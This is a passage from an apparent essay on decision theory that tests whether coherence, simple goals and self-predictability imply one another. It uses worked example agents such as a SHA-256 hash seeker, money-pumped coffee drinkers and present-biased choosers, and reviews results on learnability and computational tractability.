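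| Yes | No | Yes | *Ranker*: stores a random ranking of 1,000 items and looks up its choices |
| Yes | No | No | *Courier*: gives arbitrary values to 1,000 addresses and plans the best route |
| No | Yes | Yes | *Coffee drinker*: has circular tastes and foresees what they will cost |
| No | Yes | No | *Scrambler*: runs a short program for hours to make each choice |
| No | No | Yes | *Table reader*: looks up each choice in a memorised table of coin tosses |
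| No | No | No | *Scrambled-table reader*: combines that table with the scrambler's long calculation |

All three properties come in degrees, so the table depends on cut-offs. The agents marked coherent pass the stricter test of having an expected utility maximiser's preferences. Those marked incoherent fail even the weaker test of resisting money pumps. Agents with preferential gaps fall between the two groups and are not in the table.

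An agent counts as simple here if a Python program of at most 300 characters can compute which of any two outcomes the agent prefers. The test uses preferences rather than utility functions because the incoherent agents have no utility function. An agent is self-predictable if it can name its exact choice within a second of learning what options it will have tomorrow. We assume that every agent's computer performs a million steps a second.

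### The hash seeker

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input, such as a number or a file, into a string of 256 bits called the input's *hash*. The same input always gives the same hash, but a slightly different input gives a hash that looks unrelated. The hash seeker wants to submit a number whose hash begins with 32 zero bits. It tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and submits the first number that works.

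An agent that wants only to submit a number whose SHA-256 hash begins with 32 zeros has coherent preferences. Its utility is 1 if the number works and 0 otherwise, so it ranks lotteries by their chance of success. No trader can lead it through a cycle of trades, because it can compare any two numbers by hashing both. Its preferences are also simple, since Python includes SHA-256 and the test takes one line of code. Even the number it finally submits has a short description, "the first number whose hash begins with 32 zeros".

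But the agent can't say in advance which number that will be. Each try has a 1 in 2³² chance of working, so by the rule in Cook's *bitcoin proof of work* (2025), the search takes 2³² (about 4.3 billion) tries on average, or 72 minutes at a million tries a second. In the one second allowed for a forecast, the agent has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding its answer. Otherwise it has to spread its forecast over billions of numbers, and its average surprise is about 33 bits. If the first 4.3 billion numbers fail, the agent should still expect to try another 4.3 billion.

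The agent can easily make a less specific prediction. It can be almost certain that it will submit *some* number whose hash begins with 32 zeros, so it fails the test only because the test requires it to predict the exact number.

The example also depends on suitable inputs being slow to find. According to *Hash Functions*, a page by NIST, the US standards agency, an approved hash function should have *preimage resistance*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a randomly chosen hash. No shortcut is publicly known for SHA-256. If the hash seeker were told of one, it could predict its choice at once, even though its preferences hadn't changed.

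A player of matching pennies can have a simple, coherent goal and still be unable to predict its own moves. The player wins if the two coins match, so its goal is simple, and it prefers whatever gives the best chance of winning, so it is coherent. Suppose its opponent can read its memory before each round. If the player has already settled on heads, the opponent shows tails and wins. The player does best by tossing its coin at the last moment, which wins half the time. It then has 1 bit of uncertainty about its own move each round. More computing power wouldn't reduce this, so the example doesn't depend on any assumption about computational shortcuts.

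The opponent's access to the player's memory matters here because without it, the player could toss its coin 100 times the night before and memorise the results. It would then know its moves in advance, but its opponent wouldn't, as with someone who has secretly decided to open with rock.

### The ranker and the courier

The ranker keeps a random ranking of 1,000 items in memory. When someone offers it two items, it looks up their positions and takes the one ranked higher. It is coherent because its preferences follow one order, and we can extend them to lotteries by giving the top item a utility of 1,000, the next 999, and so on. It isn't simple, because a random ranking takes about 8,530 bits to describe and 300 characters hold only 2,400. It is self-predictable because it can look up its choice as soon as it knows which two items it will face.

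The 8,530 bits come to just over a kilobyte, which is very little for a computer. A ranking of a million items would take up about 18.5 million bits, but looking up two positions would take no noticeable extra time. A longer goal therefore needs more memory, but it doesn't have to make the agent's choices harder to forecast.

The ranker can't forecast tomorrow's choice unless someone tells it what the options will be, so critics may say that comparing it with the hash seeker is unfair. But the hash seeker already knows everything about its situation, including the function, the target and its own search method, and it still can't name its choice in time.

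The courier's goal takes a long description and is hard to optimize. It assigns each of 1,000 addresses an arbitrary value between 0 and about a million, and it wants to maximize the total value of the addresses it visits. It has enough fuel for roughly 20 stops, depending on how far apart they are. Its preferences are coherent because it ranks routes by total value and lotteries over routes by expected total value. They aren't simple, because specifying the address values alone takes about 20,000 bits.

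There are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 20 addresses and put them in order. A good planning program can rule out most of these without examining them, but no known method is quick on every map. On a hard map, the courier won't know which route it will take until it has finished nearly all the planning. It may have to set off before then with the best route it has found so far. Its preferences are still coherent even if a better route exists.

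The length of the courier's goal and the difficulty of its planning have separate causes, so either can change without the other. If every address had the same value, the goal would be "visit as many as possible", but planning the route would still be hard. If all the addresses stood along a single road, planning would be easy however arbitrary their values were, because the courier would just stop at each one until the fuel ran out.

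### The coffee drinker

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. The drinker prefers the sweeter cup when they can taste a difference and the cup with less sugar when they can't. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Suppose a drinker chooses between any two of three cups by following a rule, and the resulting preferences form a cycle. Any preferences over three cups are short to state, but this rule would be just as short for a thousand cups, so the drinker's goals are simple. They are also self-predictable, because the drinker can forecast each choice by applying the rule. However, they are not coherent, because the preferences are cyclic.

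The drinker avoids the ordinary money pump by looking ahead. Suppose they have the cup with one lump, and a trader plans to offer three lumps for it, then two lumps for the three, and finally one lump in exchange for the two and a small payment. The drinker knows they would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with one lump and less money. They prefer three lumps to that, so they accept the first offer, refuse the second and pay nothing.

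Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reverse the order of the offers so that foresight leads to the loss. The drinker again starts with one lump, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. Pay a small amount and keep the cup with one lump.
2. Swap it for the cup with two lumps.
3. Swap it for the cup with three lumps.

The drinker knows they would accept the third offer, because they prefer three lumps to one. Refusing the second offer would therefore get them three lumps. They prefer two, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then get them two lumps. They prefer one lump to two enough to make the small payment, so they accept the first offer. They could have kept the same cup without paying by refusing all three offers.

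An earlier pump by Rabinowicz also worked on agents with foresight, but it required the agent to trust itself to choose sensibly even after a choice that wasn't sensible. The newer pump needs only a weaker assumption, that the drinker keeps this trust as long as they have made no mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were sensible. The drinker would then still trust themselves at the second offer, and would see that refusing it leads to three lumps, which they like less than two. So they would take the two lumps. But they prefer paying for one lump to having two, so refusing the first offer wasn't sensible.

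The loss can be very large. Suppose that, whatever the prices are, the drinker still prefers the same option in each neighbouring pair of the cycle when it costs one cent more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a sequence of about 100 million possible offers, each costing one cent less than the one before. By the same reasoning, the drinker accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep a cup they already have.

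One reply is that the payment makes sense, because the drinker knows they would trade the free cup away later and so can't end up with it. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying may be rational at that point and places the fault in the preferences that make it rational. This seems right, and it explains how an agent can predict itself accurately and still face a sure loss. The drinker makes no error in forecasting or planning, so better forecasts would not prevent the loss.

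### The present-biased chooser

Some agents' preferences are consistent on any one day but reverse as time passes, as in the earlier choice between $1,000 and $1,400. For example, an agent might count today's rewards in full and halve all later ones. Suppose it can have 10 on day one or 15 on day two. On day zero these are worth 5 and 7.5 to it, so it prefers to wait for the 15. On day one they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10.

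The economist Robert Strotz analysed this pattern in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). In his model, an agent is sure to keep to its plans only if it discounts the future at a constant rate. An agent that takes 20% off for each day of delay values the two rewards at 8 and 9.6 on day zero and at 10 and 12 on day one, so it prefers to wait on both days. The agent that halves later rewards gives days one and two equal weight on day zero, but on day one it gives that day twice the weight of day two.

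According to Strotz, an agent that knows its preferences will change can restrict its later options, even if it gives something up to do so, or choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. Strotz restricted his own options by taking an academic salary in twelve payments a year instead of nine, although the earlier payments would have earned interest. Economists call an agent *sophisticated* if it correctly forecasts its later choices and plans around them, and *naive* if it wrongly expects to keep its present preferences.

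The sophisticated chooser is simple, because "halve everything after today" covers all its preferences, and it is self-predictable, because it knows on day zero that it will take the 10. But a trader can still make it pay, like the coffee drinker, for something it could have had for free. Suppose it holds the claim to 15 and knows that it can exchange this for the 10 tomorrow. On day zero it would pay up to 2.5 to cancel the exchange, although it could keep the 15 for free by declining.

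This agent is incoherent only because it ranks the same two rewards differently on different days, though its behaviour may look orderly. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls a plan that the agent doesn't later revise "effectively consistent", and finds that such plans can make an agent less vulnerable to the sure losses of a Dutch book. A sophisticated chooser that expects to take the 10, and then takes it, keeps to its plan.

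Present bias is also the best case for separating self-predictability from preferences, because we can vary self-predictability while holding preferences fixed. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* compares naive and sophisticated people who both value later rewards at half. A cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays. In one case, each person has a ticket for only one film. In the other, they must miss one film to write a report, which brings the same later benefit whenever they write it.

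| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the one film seen | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Value of the one film missed | 3 | 13 | 5 |

With the ticket, the naive person skips the first two films because they expect to wait for the best one, which is worth 6.5 to them in advance. On the third Saturday they give in, because 8 now is more than 6.5. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second, waiting would be worth only half of 8 and they would take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting is therefore worth only half of 5, so they use their ticket on the worst film.

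Foresight helps with the report. The naive person keeps putting it off and has to miss the best film. The sophisticated person sees that delaying beyond the second Saturday would mean missing the best film, and writes the report that day.

Sometimes foresight makes no difference to what an agent does. In an example from *Sophisticated present bias* by Collins, an agent can have $100 at one date or $110 at the next. Both the naive and the sophisticated agent take the $100, but only the sophisticated one expected to. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell which one is self-predictable.

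### The scrambler and the table reader

The naive chooser has only one of the three properties, simplicity. It follows the same short rule as the sophisticated chooser and has the same preference reversal, but it predicts its own choices wrongly. If it is 99% sure on day zero that it will wait for the 15 and then takes the 10, its surprise is 6.6 bits. It could become sophisticated by learning from experience.

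The scrambler is an agent that chooses between items numbered from 1 to 1,000. For each pair, it writes down the two numbers, smaller first, and applies SHA-256 to them. It then applies SHA-256 to the result, and keeps going until it has done this ten billion times. If the last bit of the final hash is 0, it prefers the lower-numbered item, and otherwise the higher-numbered one. The whole rule takes fewer than 300 characters of Python.

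For practical purposes, the scrambler's preferences look like independent coin tosses, so about a quarter of all sets of three items should form cycles. Among 1,000 items, that is more than 40 million cycles. A trader who tested sets at random would usually find one within a few attempts.

The scrambler also can't forecast its choices in time. Ten billion steps take nearly three hours, and until it finishes them, it can only guess. A thousand computers would help the hash seeker by searching different numbers at once, but they wouldn't help with any one of the scrambler's choices, because each step depends on the result of the one before and there is no publicly known way to skip ahead.

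The scrambler could work out its choice for each of the 499,500 pairs in advance and store the answers, which would take one computer about 158 years. It could then forecast any choice in a single step, so it would be self-predictable. Its preferences would not change, and their shortest description would still be the short program.

The table reader starts with a stored table of answers, one for each pair of options, each decided by a coin toss. It can predict any of its choices by looking it up. Like the scrambler, it has cyclic preferences, so it isn't coherent. It isn't simple either, because almost no table of 499,500 coin tosses has a description much shorter than the table itself.

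An observer who had only the table reader's answers and the scrambler's stored answers would find it very hard to tell which was which, because both look random. The observer could also never rule out that a short program had produced the table reader's answers, because we can't prove that a string has no short description. Two agents can therefore differ in simplicity even if nobody can detect the difference from their behaviour.

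The eighth agent combines the two methods. It looks up its answer in the table of coin tosses, then runs the scrambler's calculation and reverses the answer if the final bit is 1. The table makes its preferences long to describe, and the calculation makes them slow to predict. They contain as many cycles as the preferences produced by either method alone.

### Are these agents too artificial?

Several of these agents have close counterparts in ordinary life. Much like the hash seeker, computers that mine Bitcoin search for an input whose hash, after two rounds of SHA-256, falls below a target. In June 2025, Cook put the target at about 80 leading zero bits, which takes 2⁴⁸ times as many tries as the hash seeker needs. Present-biased people are also common. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that people partly foresee their own lapses, but they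 think most people underestimate those lapses.

The scrambler and the table reader are harder to defend as realistic, since nobody has a reason to build them except as examples. They also show more than is needed, since three other cases are enough to establish that no two of the properties imply the third. The hash seeker is coherent and simple but not self-predictable, the ranker is coherent and self-predictable but not simple, and the coffee drinker is simple and self-predictable but not coherent.

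### Do they have real goals?

A critic could object that the table reader makes choices but doesn't want anything. So far, all it does is pick one of two items in front of it, matching each pair with an answer much as a vending machine matches buttons with drinks.

We can make it more like an agent with goals by giving it a planner. Suppose it has to choose between a lamp and a kettle in different locked rooms, and its table lists the kettle as the preferred option. With the planner, it looks for the key to the kettle's room, opens the door and finds another way in if the lock jams. It works as hard for the kettle as the money lover would for a larger sum. The planner is a general program that could serve any preferences, so adding it doesn't shorten the table or remove its cycles.

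The critic might still say that 499,500 unrelated preferences aren't a goal, because a goal has to unify an agent's choices. People often use the word this way. But if simplicity is part of the definition of "goal", then "all goals are simple" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about agents from it. We would still have to ask whether a capable agent has a goal in this sense or only a large set of preferences. The same applies if the critic makes coherence part of the definition.

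This objection is weaker against the hash seeker, which has an obvious goal, and the courier, whose many values all contribute to one total. It has some force against the coffee drinker, who has a rule for choosing but whose ultimate goal is hard to identify.

### Can we redescribe the incoherent agents as coherent?

Counting "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome made the polite guest consistent, and the same repair removes some apparent cycles. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the two options, because staying at home would then seem cowardly. Once we separate "home" from "home as a coward", the preferences form a ranking from best to worst: home, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward.

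We could try the same repair on the coffee drinker by treating "one lump, paid for, when I could have had it free" as a separate outcome. If they dislike this outcome enough, they will refuse to pay. But a similar description could excuse any sequence of choices, so *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A reasonable person can care about cowardice, so the traveller's two ways of staying at home count as different. The drinker cares about taste and sugar, and a cup with one lump has the same taste and sugar whatever else was on offer.

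This limit gives plausible verdicts, but like the proposal to group similar histories together, it depends on a separate judgment about which differences matter. Someone who really minded paying for what they could have had free might reasonably reject it. The verdict on the coffee drinker is therefore less secure than those on the hash seeker and the ranker, which don't depend on any redescription.

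We can redescribe the present-biased chooser instead of the outcomes. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns managing an estate, each with his own favourites. If we treat each day's chooser as a separate agent, each one is coherent and they merely disagree. But then the sophisticated chooser is predicting a different agent, the one who takes the 10, and nobody's forecasts of their later choices would count towards self-predictability.

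Suppose we allow every redescription anyway. All eight agents then become coherent, as any agent does when outcomes are whole histories. The table reader's preferences still take 499,500 bits to describe, and the scrambler still needs nearly three hours to forecast a choice. The objection would remove the examples of incoherent agents, but coherence would then be compatible with any length of description and any degree of self-predictability, which makes it even clearer that coherence implies neither simplicity nor self-predictability.

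### Possible agents and likely agents

We can't infer one of these properties from another using only their definitions, because one of the agents above is a counterexample to each such inference. The inference needs a further premise, for example about how much time the agent has, how it learned its preferences or who designed it. Such a premise may be easy to add. If we assume that an agent decides quickly and can run its decision process in advance on the same inputs, it can forecast its decisions, and the hash seeker is no longer a counterexample.

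We can't work out how often each combination occurs by counting possible agents. Of all the tables of strict preferences between pairs from 1,000 items, only about 1 in 2⁴⁹⁰'⁹⁷⁰ is free of cycles, so if agents got their preferences by tossing coins, we could be sure of never meeting a coherent one. But agents don't get their preferences that way, and someone who programs an agent to maximise a score makes it coherent from the start.

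*Money-Pump Arguments* takes a similar view of its own examples. It counts preferences as irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. It doesn't assume that anyone is likely to meet a trader with the right series of offers, or that cyclic preferences usually do harm. By this standard, the coffee drinker could be irrational without ever losing any money, but the standard gives us no reason to expect that experience will correct their tastes.

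Claims about likely agents therefore need a different kind of support. Katja Grace makes one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a reply to Rohin Shah's criticism of the link between coherence and goal-directed AI. The force is a tendency, so agents may resist it or never encounter it. The table reader can't refute such a claim, just as one light tall person doesn't refute the claim that taller people tend to be heavier. Testing it would require evidence about whether training, competition or an agent's own revisions tend to remove cycles from its preferences, and whether they also make those preferences shorter to describe or easier to predict.

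## Where the properties do support one another

Some of the three properties are connected once we add assumptions about how an agent learns, remembers or computes.

### Teaching a preference by example

Many comparisons in everyday language, such as "taller than" and "to the right of", are orderings. In *Why Are Certain Properties of Binary Relations Relatively More Common*, Rubinstein (1996) asked why, and part of the answer is that examples convey an ordering easily. In *Economics and Language*, Rubinstein (2000) illustrates this with a hunter who wants to teach his son which of any two animals to chase. The son knows that the rule is a ranking but doesn't know the order.

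The hunter needs 999 examples to teach his son a ranking of 1,000 kinds of animal. He compares the top animal with the second, the second with the third, and so on, and the son works out the other 498,501 comparisons by transitivity. No smaller set is enough, because if the hunter leaves out a pair of neighbours, swapping those two gives another ranking that fits every example. If the son couldn't assume any pattern, he would need all 499,500 comparisons.

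In small sets, cycles can take fewer examples to describe than rankings. If the son knows that his father's preferences among three animals form a cycle, he can work them all out from one example, whereas a ranking of three takes two. Rubinstein also describes a pattern of five items, each preferred to exactly two others, that takes three examples instead of the four needed for a ranking. But in large sets, no pattern of strict preferences needs many fewer examples than there are items, so rankings take close to the fewest possible.

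This count leaves out the length of the pattern itself, which the son knows before the lesson starts. "It is a ranking" takes a few words however many animals there are. If the table were filled in by coin tosses, the pattern left after removing the animals' names would contain about 491,000 of the table's 499,500 bits. Coherence therefore helps because it is a short pattern that covers every pair. The ranking itself may still be long, since the hunter's 999 examples together give the whole order from top to bottom.

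An ordering also lets a speaker pick out things that have no name, as in "the third tree from the right". Rubinstein proves that, for finite sets, only an ordering can do this for every item in every subset. In a cycle of three, any description of one item's position also fits the other two, so an agent with cyclic preferences can't refer to "my second choice".

### Learning from whatever choices come up

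Most learners can't pick the most informative examples and have to work with the choices they happen to see. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, studied this case with the standard *probably approximately correct* learning model. In this model, a learner sees randomly drawn choices and must, with high probability, correctly predict most further choices from the same source. Kalai proved that if the choices follow a ranking, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of options. No family of choice rules that treats all the options alike is easier to learn in this sense.

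Coherence can help an agent predict itself. If the ranker could no longer read its stored list but remembered its past choices, it could learn to forecast itself from a fairly small sample of them, as long as its preferences stayed the same and future pairs came up in roughly the same way as past ones. Such a record would not help the table reader, because its choices were set by coin tosses. After it had seen half of the tosses, each of the others would still carry 1 bit of surprise.

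Some incoherent agents are almost as easy to learn. Suppose someone choosing between two flats prefers the one that is better on at least two of price, size and location. These preferences can contain cycles. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, proved that a learner may have to see every pair to learn such preferences exactly. Even if all the other pairs fit a ranking, the last may contradict it. But the number of random examples needed to predict most of the choices again grows only in proportion to the number of flats.

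An observer therefore benefits from assuming that an agent is coherent but can't easily confirm it. If the agent might be using three criteria, the observer has to check every pair of options to confirm that its preferences contain no cycle. The flat-hunter is learnable because a few rankings produce all of their choices, so the learnability comes from simplicity rather than coherence.

### Remembering the best option so far

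Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, measures a different kind of simplicity, the memory an agent needs while choosing. The model is an automaton that reads a list of options one at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and its current state is all it remembers of the options it has already read. After each option, it either chooses and stops or continues in the same state or a new one, but it must choose by the end of the list. The complexity of a choice rule is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

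The simplest rule is to take the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. This rule, which economists call *satisficing*, needs one state because the agent only has to know that it hasn't stopped yet. Real choices often look like this. A 1981 internal study at American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time.

Maximising takes more memory. Suppose the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the agent prefers higher numbers. It starts in a state that means "nothing better than 1 so far", and moves to a different state when the best so far is 2 or 3, with one state for each. If it reads a 4, it stops, because nothing can be better. It therefore needs three states for four options and, in general, n − 1 states for n options.

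Salant proves that no rule can use fewer states if it always makes the same choice from two options whichever comes first. The proof has two steps:

1. The automaton can stop immediately on at most one option. If it stopped on both x and y, it would take x from the list "x, y" and y from the list "y, x".
2. The automaton can't enter the same state after two different options. Suppose it did so after a and b, and the rule is to choose a over b. When it read b next, it would have to choose a. But it would then also choose a from the list "b, b", which doesn't contain a.

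Salant shows that maximising a ranking requires a separate state for every option except at most one. A rule that ignores order in lists of any length but doesn't follow a ranking needs at least one more state than that. Sen's polite guest, who always leaves the best item and takes the second-best, is an example, because the guest has to remember both items.

Cyclic preferences can require more states than a ranking. An agent that ranks three items needs two states. If its preferences form a cycle instead, it can't stop early, because each item loses to another. It needs four states, one to start in and a separate one after each item.

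This links coherence to simplicity, but only to a limited extent. For 1,000 options, maximising takes 999 states, which fit in 10 bits of memory. The ranking is in the automaton's rules for moving between states. Salant's measure doesn't count the length of those rules, so a random ranking and an alphabetical one have the same complexity by that measure.

The result also depends on the requirement that order shouldn't matter. Without it, saving memory can lead the agent away from maximising. Salant works out the best rule for an agent with only a few states. The agent remembers a few important options and accepts any other option that is good enough compared with the best of those it has seen. Such an agent tends to favour options near the start of the list, may choose an option only because it comes last, and sometimes does worse when the list gets longer.

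An agent can still be coherent when its choices depend on the order of its options. "Rational choice" in this model means following a strict ranking, with no ties. If we allow ties, the simple satisficer maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every satisfactory option and 0 to every other. It is indifferent between the satisfactory options, so it takes whichever comes first, and no trader could exploit this.

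There is experimental evidence that people economise on states. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, gave people bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options and learns about their payoffs from the results. The best procedure was moderately complex, and most people used one with fewer states, which often lowered their payoffs. When the computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best procedure. This is good evidence that memory was the obstacle, because behaviour changed when the experiment reduced the burden on memory.

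### When a short formula is hard to maximise

An agent can also run out of time. Suppose an investor will receive five payments, worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. For each one, they must decide in advance whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. One toss settles all five. If H is the total for heads and T the total for tails, and the investor's utility is the square root of their total, their expected utility is

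½√H + ½√T.

Under square-root utility, extra money adds less utility when the total is already high, so the investor does best by making H and T as equal as possible. Here 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4 both equal 15, which gives an expected utility of about 3.873, compared with 2.739 for putting everything on heads.

With five payments, the investor can check every split. With 60, the utility function, "the square root of the total", is still only a few words long, but there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ splits, and checking a million a second would take about 18,000 years. Some methods are faster than checking every split, but no known method is fast for every list of payments. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a famous hard problem in computer science.

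If the investor's utility equaled the total, every split would have an expected utility of 15, and the investor could decide about each payment without considering the others.

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) proves a general theorem about this contrast for agents that choose among risky options with many components, such as the incomes from different assets. An agent's choices are *tractable* if some program can make them in time at most polynomial in the length of the menu's description. They are *symmetric* if the agent doesn't care which component a given amount comes from. The theorem assumes the conjecture P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. If it is true, there are problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time but that no program can always solve in polynomial time.

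Under these assumptions, an agent with symmetric preferences can tractably maximise expected utility only if its utility function is separable:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent with separable goals can make each choice in isolation, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. If the agent cares only about total income, separability requires its utility function to be linear, so it must be risk-neutral. Exact maximisation is intractable for any nonlinear utility function, even one with a short formula.

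The difficulty comes from risk. Without uncertainty, the investor could maximise the square root of the total by maximising the total, since both functions rank totals in the same order. But they can rank lotteries differently, so this shortcut may fail when the outcome depends on a coin flip.

A utility function can also be long to describe but easy to act on. An agent might score each of 1,000 components using a separate, arbitrary table of numbers and add up the scores. Describing its utility function would take a lot of space, but the agent could choose each component by looking at one table, and could forecast that choice without working out the others. Separability therefore supports self-predictability, which a short description does not do on its own.

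In Camara's model, separability makes choice tractable on menus where the agent can choose each component freely. The courier adds up the values of its addresses and still can't plan quickly. This doesn't contradict Camara's result, because the courier's fuel limit means that visiting one address may rule out another.

If preferences aren't symmetric, the utility function can include some interactions between components. Suppose someone is choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. The value of each purchase depends on the location but not on the other purchase, so the person can work out the best purchases for each location separately and then choose the location. Camara calls this *dynamic choice bracketing* and proves, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, that rational and tractable choice always takes this form, so the interactions have to be sparse.

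One objection is that computer scientists judge a method by its slowest case, which an agent may rarely meet. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, answers with the example of a program that takes a minute on 99% of its inputs and a year on the rest. An agent could sensibly run the program for a minute and settle for something worse if there was no answer yet, but it would no longer maximise expected utility every time, which the axioms require. This answer is right about the axioms, but it also means that the theorem doesn't rule out agents that are coherent in nearly every choice they actually face.

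### Giving up coherence to do better

An agent that can't maximise its objective exactly might aim to come close. The investor can do this quickly by taking the payments from largest to smallest and adding each one to the side with the smaller total so far. The 8 goes on heads, the 7 and the 6 on tails, the 5 on heads and the 4 on either side. The totals are 17 and 13, and the expected utility is about 3.864, 99.8% of the best possible.

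Camara proves that, for many objectives, an agent can have at most two of three properties: coherence in the strict sense, tractability and near-optimality. Near-optimality here means guaranteeing some fixed share, however small, of the best possible payoff.

| The agent keeps | It gives up | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and near-optimality | Tractability | It finds the exact optimum, however long that takes |
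| Coherence and tractability | Near-optimality | It maximises a separable function instead of its real objective |
| Tractability and near-optimality | Coherence | It uses an approximation method |

The proof assumes another standard conjecture about hard problems, again somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. If it holds, an agent whose choices must fit *some* utility function can't guarantee even a tiny share of what it could have had. Some approximation methods guarantee at least half, but their choices don't maximise the expected value of any utility function. An agent using these methods does better by its own standards than it would if it satisfied the axioms, even though an observer might call it irrational.

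The incoherence may be mild. Some of these methods are "greedy" and violate continuity, the axiom that money-pump arguments support least, while others choose partly at random. Neither violation implies that the agent has cyclic preferences or that a trader could exploit it. The agent's objective may also be coherent, since only its choices violate the axioms. So the trilemma counts against inferring that a competent agent chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, but not against the requirement that preferences be free of cycles.

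A well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows what bracketing can cost. People made two choices at once:

- either a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- either a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When the experimenters presented the combined lotteries, everyone chose the better one.

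Whether these people were coherent depends on what we count as an outcome. A separable utility function can represent their choices if an outcome is a pair of results, one from each choice, but if an outcome is the total amount of money, they chose a dominated option. The axioms allow either description, so someone who brackets narrowly can satisfy them and still give up money without gaining anything in return.

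In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) tested how common narrow bracketing is, where people decide each part of a problem without considering the others. Their subjects divided money between risky assets, shared it between other people, or shopped for fictitious goods whose value the experimenters had set. Each task had several parts, and payment depended only on the combined result. In each experiment, between 40% and 43% of subjects made choices that were consistent with narrow bracketing but not with considering the parts together. At most 15% showed the opposite pattern, and the rest fitted neither. After adjusting for the range of behaviour each model allowed, Ellis and Freeman classed 73% of subjects as narrow bracketers and 14% as broad ones.

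These results match the behaviour Camara's theorem predicts, but they don't show that computational limits cause it. Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations, few enough to compare with pencil and paper. People may bracket small problems out of a habit that serves them well in large ones, or they may not notice that the parts interact. Ellis and Freeman say they measured bracketing and didn't try to separate these explanations.

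### Plans an agent will keep

Coherence can make it easier for an agent to forecast its own choices. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, keeps the same utility function and updates its probabilities in the standard way. Today it makes the best plan it can, including how it will respond to anything it might learn. If it had some chance of reaching a point where it would prefer to depart from the plan, then a plan that included the departure would have had a higher expected utility from the start, and the original plan would not have been the best one. So the agent can forecast what it will do by working out what it now wants itself to do, except where options are equally good.

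Agents that violate independence lose this shortcut. The agent in the earlier example prefers an apple to an orange, but prefers a ticket for an orange on heads to a ticket for an apple on heads. Before the toss, it plans to get an orange if the coin lands heads, but once it does, the agent wants the apple. The present-biased chooser also changes its mind. Agents like these can still predict themselves, but they need a separate model of what they will want later.

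The shortcut doesn't help every coherent agent. The hash seeker will keep to its plan of submitting the first number that works, but it can't identify that number without searching for it.

Foresight saved the coffee drinker from the ordinary money pump, and it can also lead an incoherent agent to refuse the very first trade. Take the earlier agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay at least 1 for each swap. It holds C and 10 in cash, and it knows that a trader will offer B for C plus 1 and then, if it accepts, A for B plus 1. There are three ways this can end:

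- It refuses the first offer and keeps C and 10.
- It accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and has B and 9.
- It accepts both offers and has A and 8.

If the agent considers each offer separately, it accepts both and ends with something it likes less than what it started with. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. It knows it would accept the second offer, because it prefers A to B by enough to pay 1, so it would not stop at B. The first offer is therefore in effect a choice between keeping C with 10 and ending up with A with 8. The agent prefers C to A, so it refuses the first offer and loses nothing.

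The agent's preferences are still cyclic. If the trader promised to make no second offer, the agent would pay 1 to swap C for B, and anyone who asked it to compare the three items in pairs would find the cycle. The agent is also protected only if it knows the second offer is coming. If it doesn't expect that offer, it accepts the first. If it thinks a second offer is merely possible, it can't weigh the risk by expected utility, because no utility function represents its preferences.

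In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, the same kind of foresight led the coffee drinker to pay and get nothing in return. The drinker could avoid the payment by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to it. But they would then have to turn down three lumps at the last offer, although they prefer three lumps to one. The resolution is not their favourite plan at the start either, since with cyclic preferences there is always another plan they like better.

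An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid more money pumps if it can stick to a resolution as well as foresee its choices, though it will sometimes have to act against its current preferences. Those preferences are still cyclic, so an agent that foresees its choices and avoids a particular loss isn't necessarily coherent.

### Predicting people from a dozen rules

Simple procedures can make choices predictable even when no single utility function produces them. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, tried to predict how people choose between two lotteries, using data on 9,831 problems. The model contains twelve fixed rules. One selects the lottery with the better worst outcome, another selects the lottery whose most likely outcome is higher, and others follow the most striking difference in payoffs or limit regret. Two more rules ignore the payoffs, one always selecting the option on the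 left and the other the option on the right. The model learns to weight the rules according to features of the problem, such as how hard the trade-off is.

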